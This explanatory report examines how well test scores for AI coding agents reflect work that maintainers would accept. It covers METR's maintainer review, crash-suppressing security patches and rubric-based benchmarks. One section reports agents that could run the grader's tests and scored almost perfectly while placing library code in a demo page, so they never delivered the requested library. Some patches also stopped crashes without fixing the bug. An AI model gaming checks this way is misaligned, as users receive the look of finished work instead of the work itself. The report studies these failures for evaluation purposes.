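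METR had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create the risks in question, and it found that the new model was such an incremental step. Together with the score, this supports METR's conclusion more strongly than failed tasks alone would. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

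OpenAI faced the opposite case in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI treated the lack of evidence against the capability as a reason for caution. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. If it had waited for that finding before acting, the work could have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

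This rule can restrict a model that turns out to be harmless. The problem grows as models approach the maximum score on the available tests, since an agent that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to infer its limits. A developer can reduce the problem by building harder tasks and eliciting the model's best performance before a release date depends on the results.

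## Checking test results against work people would accept

A valid pass shows that the agent's change works in the cases the tests cover. In a real project, the change must also satisfy the maintainers, who may object to things that no test measures.

### Maintainers reject many patches that pass

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed.

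To measure how consistent the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Acceptance was on average 34.9 points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply that the models solved about 58% of tasks according to the tests, while maintainers would have merged patches for 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR reports that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

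The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person. METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 fixes, a 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be from 43% to 63%.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainer review (minutes) |
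|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is about six times longer when measured by tests than when measured by human review. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but the individual figures are much less certain. SWE-bench Verified's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate. Also, if success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the horizon a lot.

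### Why they rejected the patches, and what this leaves open

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. In both cases the tests had missed an error that stronger tests might have caught. Other patches worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or did not follow the project's conventions.

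The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

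The study does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its patch after a review, whereas human contributors usually can. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

Three projects are also too few for a reliable average. The adjusted gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Some conditions favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files. But METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. METR found a wrongly failed patch on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests on 49 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

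### Stopping the crash without fixing the bug

Many security benchmarks check even less than SWE-bench does. They rerun the program on an input that used to crash it, called a proof of concept, and count the bug as fixed if the crash is gone. *PatchBench* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold passes 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench under this kind of check. The model may have memorised some of the public fixes, and some of its patches may only suppress the crash.

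*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, an October 2026 study from Northwestern University, measures how much this check misses. The researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go or Rust. On each patched program, they ran the crashing input ten times, then the project's existing tests, then the tests the maintainers had added with their own fix.

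One bug made PHP's `range()` function crash on the call `range(9.9, [])`. A defensive patch can raise an error whenever either argument is not text. This stops the crash and passes all the existing tests, but `range()` is supposed to accept a mixture of numbers and text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. The maintainers' new test includes that call, so the defensive patch fails it.

Three models attempted all 112 bugs in the OpenCode scaffold:

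| Model | Crash stopped (%) | Existing tests passed (%) | Maintainers' tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

With Opus 4.7, a third of the patches that stopped the crash still failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in finding the ones that failed.

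Extra information helped the agent stop crashes much more than it helped it pass the maintainers' tests. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, it stopped the crash in 92% of the C and C++ bugs instead of 72%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. These are gains of five and two bugs out of 25, from a single run of each condition. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build with the same standard commands. Showing the agent a readable program that triggered the crash had a similar effect on the 62 Go bugs, raising the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95% and the pass rate on the maintainers' tests from 42% to 48%.

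The maintainers' tests are also imperfect. The researchers accept that some of them may be too narrow, as some of SWE-bench's are, and treat the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of the patches.

### When the agent can run the tests

An agent that can run the grader's tests while it works may deliver only what those tests check. In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, 11 of the 12 runs with test access scored almost perfectly, but in seven of them the demonstration page did work that belonged in the library. All 18 runs used the same task text, which required a reusable library and ruled out a single demonstration program.

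In the six runs without access to the 222 tests, every agent wrote a real but incomplete library that passed between 148 and 189 of them.

In the twelfth run with test access, the agent never ran the tests. It built a real library and passed 161 tests. Another agent passed 221 tests but delivered no library, so anyone who wanted the library would prefer the first result despite its lower score.

Disabling library code that the page did not use left the test results unchanged. In a run where the page did use the library, disabling the library's column-resizing code caused 12 of the 29 resizing tests to fail.

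GPT-5.5 put library functions in the page in five of its six runs with test access. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of three runs when the instructions described the tests as a development aid and "not as the goal", and in two of three when the instructions left this out. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and three runs per condition on one task cannot establish how common the behaviour is. But the experiment does show that an agent can score nearly perfectly without producing what the user asked for.

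Even the intact libraries were missing features that the tests did not check. In every run without test access, Claude prepared its library for publication and wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own, but it did neither in any of its six runs with access.

Most benchmarks don't give the agent access to their tests, so this result does not apply directly to their scores. It matters for companies that let an agent run the acceptance tests as it works. They can grade the library through a small application that the agent did not write, as Ma and colleagues did for the runs without test access. Functions that exist only in the agent's page would then fail.

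### Four ways to measure more than test passes

| Method | What it adds to tests | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer review | A judgement of design, style and scope | Hours of expert time for every new agent | Reviewers disagree, and may recognise AI-written code |
| Rubric grading | The same quality criteria for every agent | Days of expert time for every task | One maintainer's preferences, and those of the judge model |
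| Private repositories | Real tasks without a public answer | Preparing the tasks and keeping them secret | One organisation's code, which outsiders cannot check |
| Field trials | The effect on actual work | Months of observation | People choose which tasks to give an agent |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, June 2026) presents the most elaborate rubrics so far. Cognition had more than 20 open-source maintainers write 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each rubric has "blockers", faults that would stop a merge, and less serious items that add to the score. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Tests and scripts check what they can, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Claude Opus 4.8, the leader at the time, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the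 50 hardest tasks.

In one C++ task, Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning through the required new function but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. Many maintainers would agree with this rule, but some might merge the patch. Since METR's reviewers rejected 32% of fixes that their own projects had merged, a rubric by one maintainer probably includes some personal preferences. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot check the rubrics.

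A judge model may favour code written by models from its own family. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench now averages the ratings of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the change lowered scores by about 4% and made repeated judgements of the same patch more consistent.

When a company evaluates an agent on tasks from its private repository, its engineers can review the patches by their usual standards. The company still needs this review because private tasks can have weak tests too.

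Field data has the advantage of coming from real work. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 agent-written pull requests in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%. These rates are hard to compare with a benchmark score, because developers decide which tasks to give an agent and may discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. A merge also does not prove that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged agent-written fixes meant to make software faster, and 9 of them brought no significant gain or made it slower. Maintainers can also reject good patches.

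Some studies also follow the code after it is merged. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked changes made by agents and people in 182 repositories. When the share of a project's changes merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the maintenance burden of its agent-written code was about 6% higher. Review may prevent later repairs, but projects that skip it may also be less careful in other ways. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that five agents differed more from one another than from human developers on several measures of quality and maintenance. Field results for one agent may therefore not apply to another.

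Most testers can review a sample of the passing work. In a hypothetical example, an agent passes 80% of its tasks, and maintainers accept 24 of 40 randomly chosen passes. The estimated rate of acceptable work is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%, with a range of 36% to 59% from uncertainty in the review alone. The tester should also include some unlabelled human fixes, as METR did, to learn how strict the reviewers are.

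### Whether test scores still track progress

People often reply to these findings that a test score can be too high and still show which models are better and how fast they improve. METR does not claim that benchmarks are uninformative. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, says capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. By this reasoning, the sixfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would take 8 to 16 months to close.

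Becker's argument works only if acceptable work improves about as fast as test scores do, and METR's data don't show whether it does. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. When only models that were state of the art at release are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score.

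A widening gap would not refute the reply. Suppose maintainers always accept 60% of passing patches, and an agent's score rises from 40% to 80%. Acceptable work then rises from 24% to 48%, so the gap between the two grows from 16 to 32 points even though both have doubled. The better test is whether maintainers accept a different share of passing patches as the score rises.

*Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same METR study, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its evidence is that a constant merge rate fits the data better than a rising one. Five models and three projects are too few to support this conclusion, especially since the maintainers saw clear changes in the kinds of fault.

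Other evidence is mixed. The Northwestern paper reports that the pass rate on maintainers' tests improved "much more slowly" than the share of crashes stopped, but in its own figures, from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points and the share of crashes stopped by 12.5. Crash-stopping improved faster only when measured by the share of remaining failures eliminated. On Senior SWE-Bench, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 solved 40% more tasks than Opus 4.8 by tests alone, but only 14% more when code quality also counted. Opus 5 has the highest score on tests alone, at 62.1%, but ties with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.7% when quality also counts.

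Test scores are therefore a reasonable guide to large differences between models, but they don't reliably rank closely matched ones. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the longest horizon by both tests and maintainer review, while GPT-5 came second by tests but tied for last by review. Near the maximum score, tests can hardly show progress. In a September 2026 table by the benchmarking company Vals AI, the top three models score between 96.2% and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of four tasks. Detecting any remaining differences in how acceptable their patches are would require review or another measure of quality.
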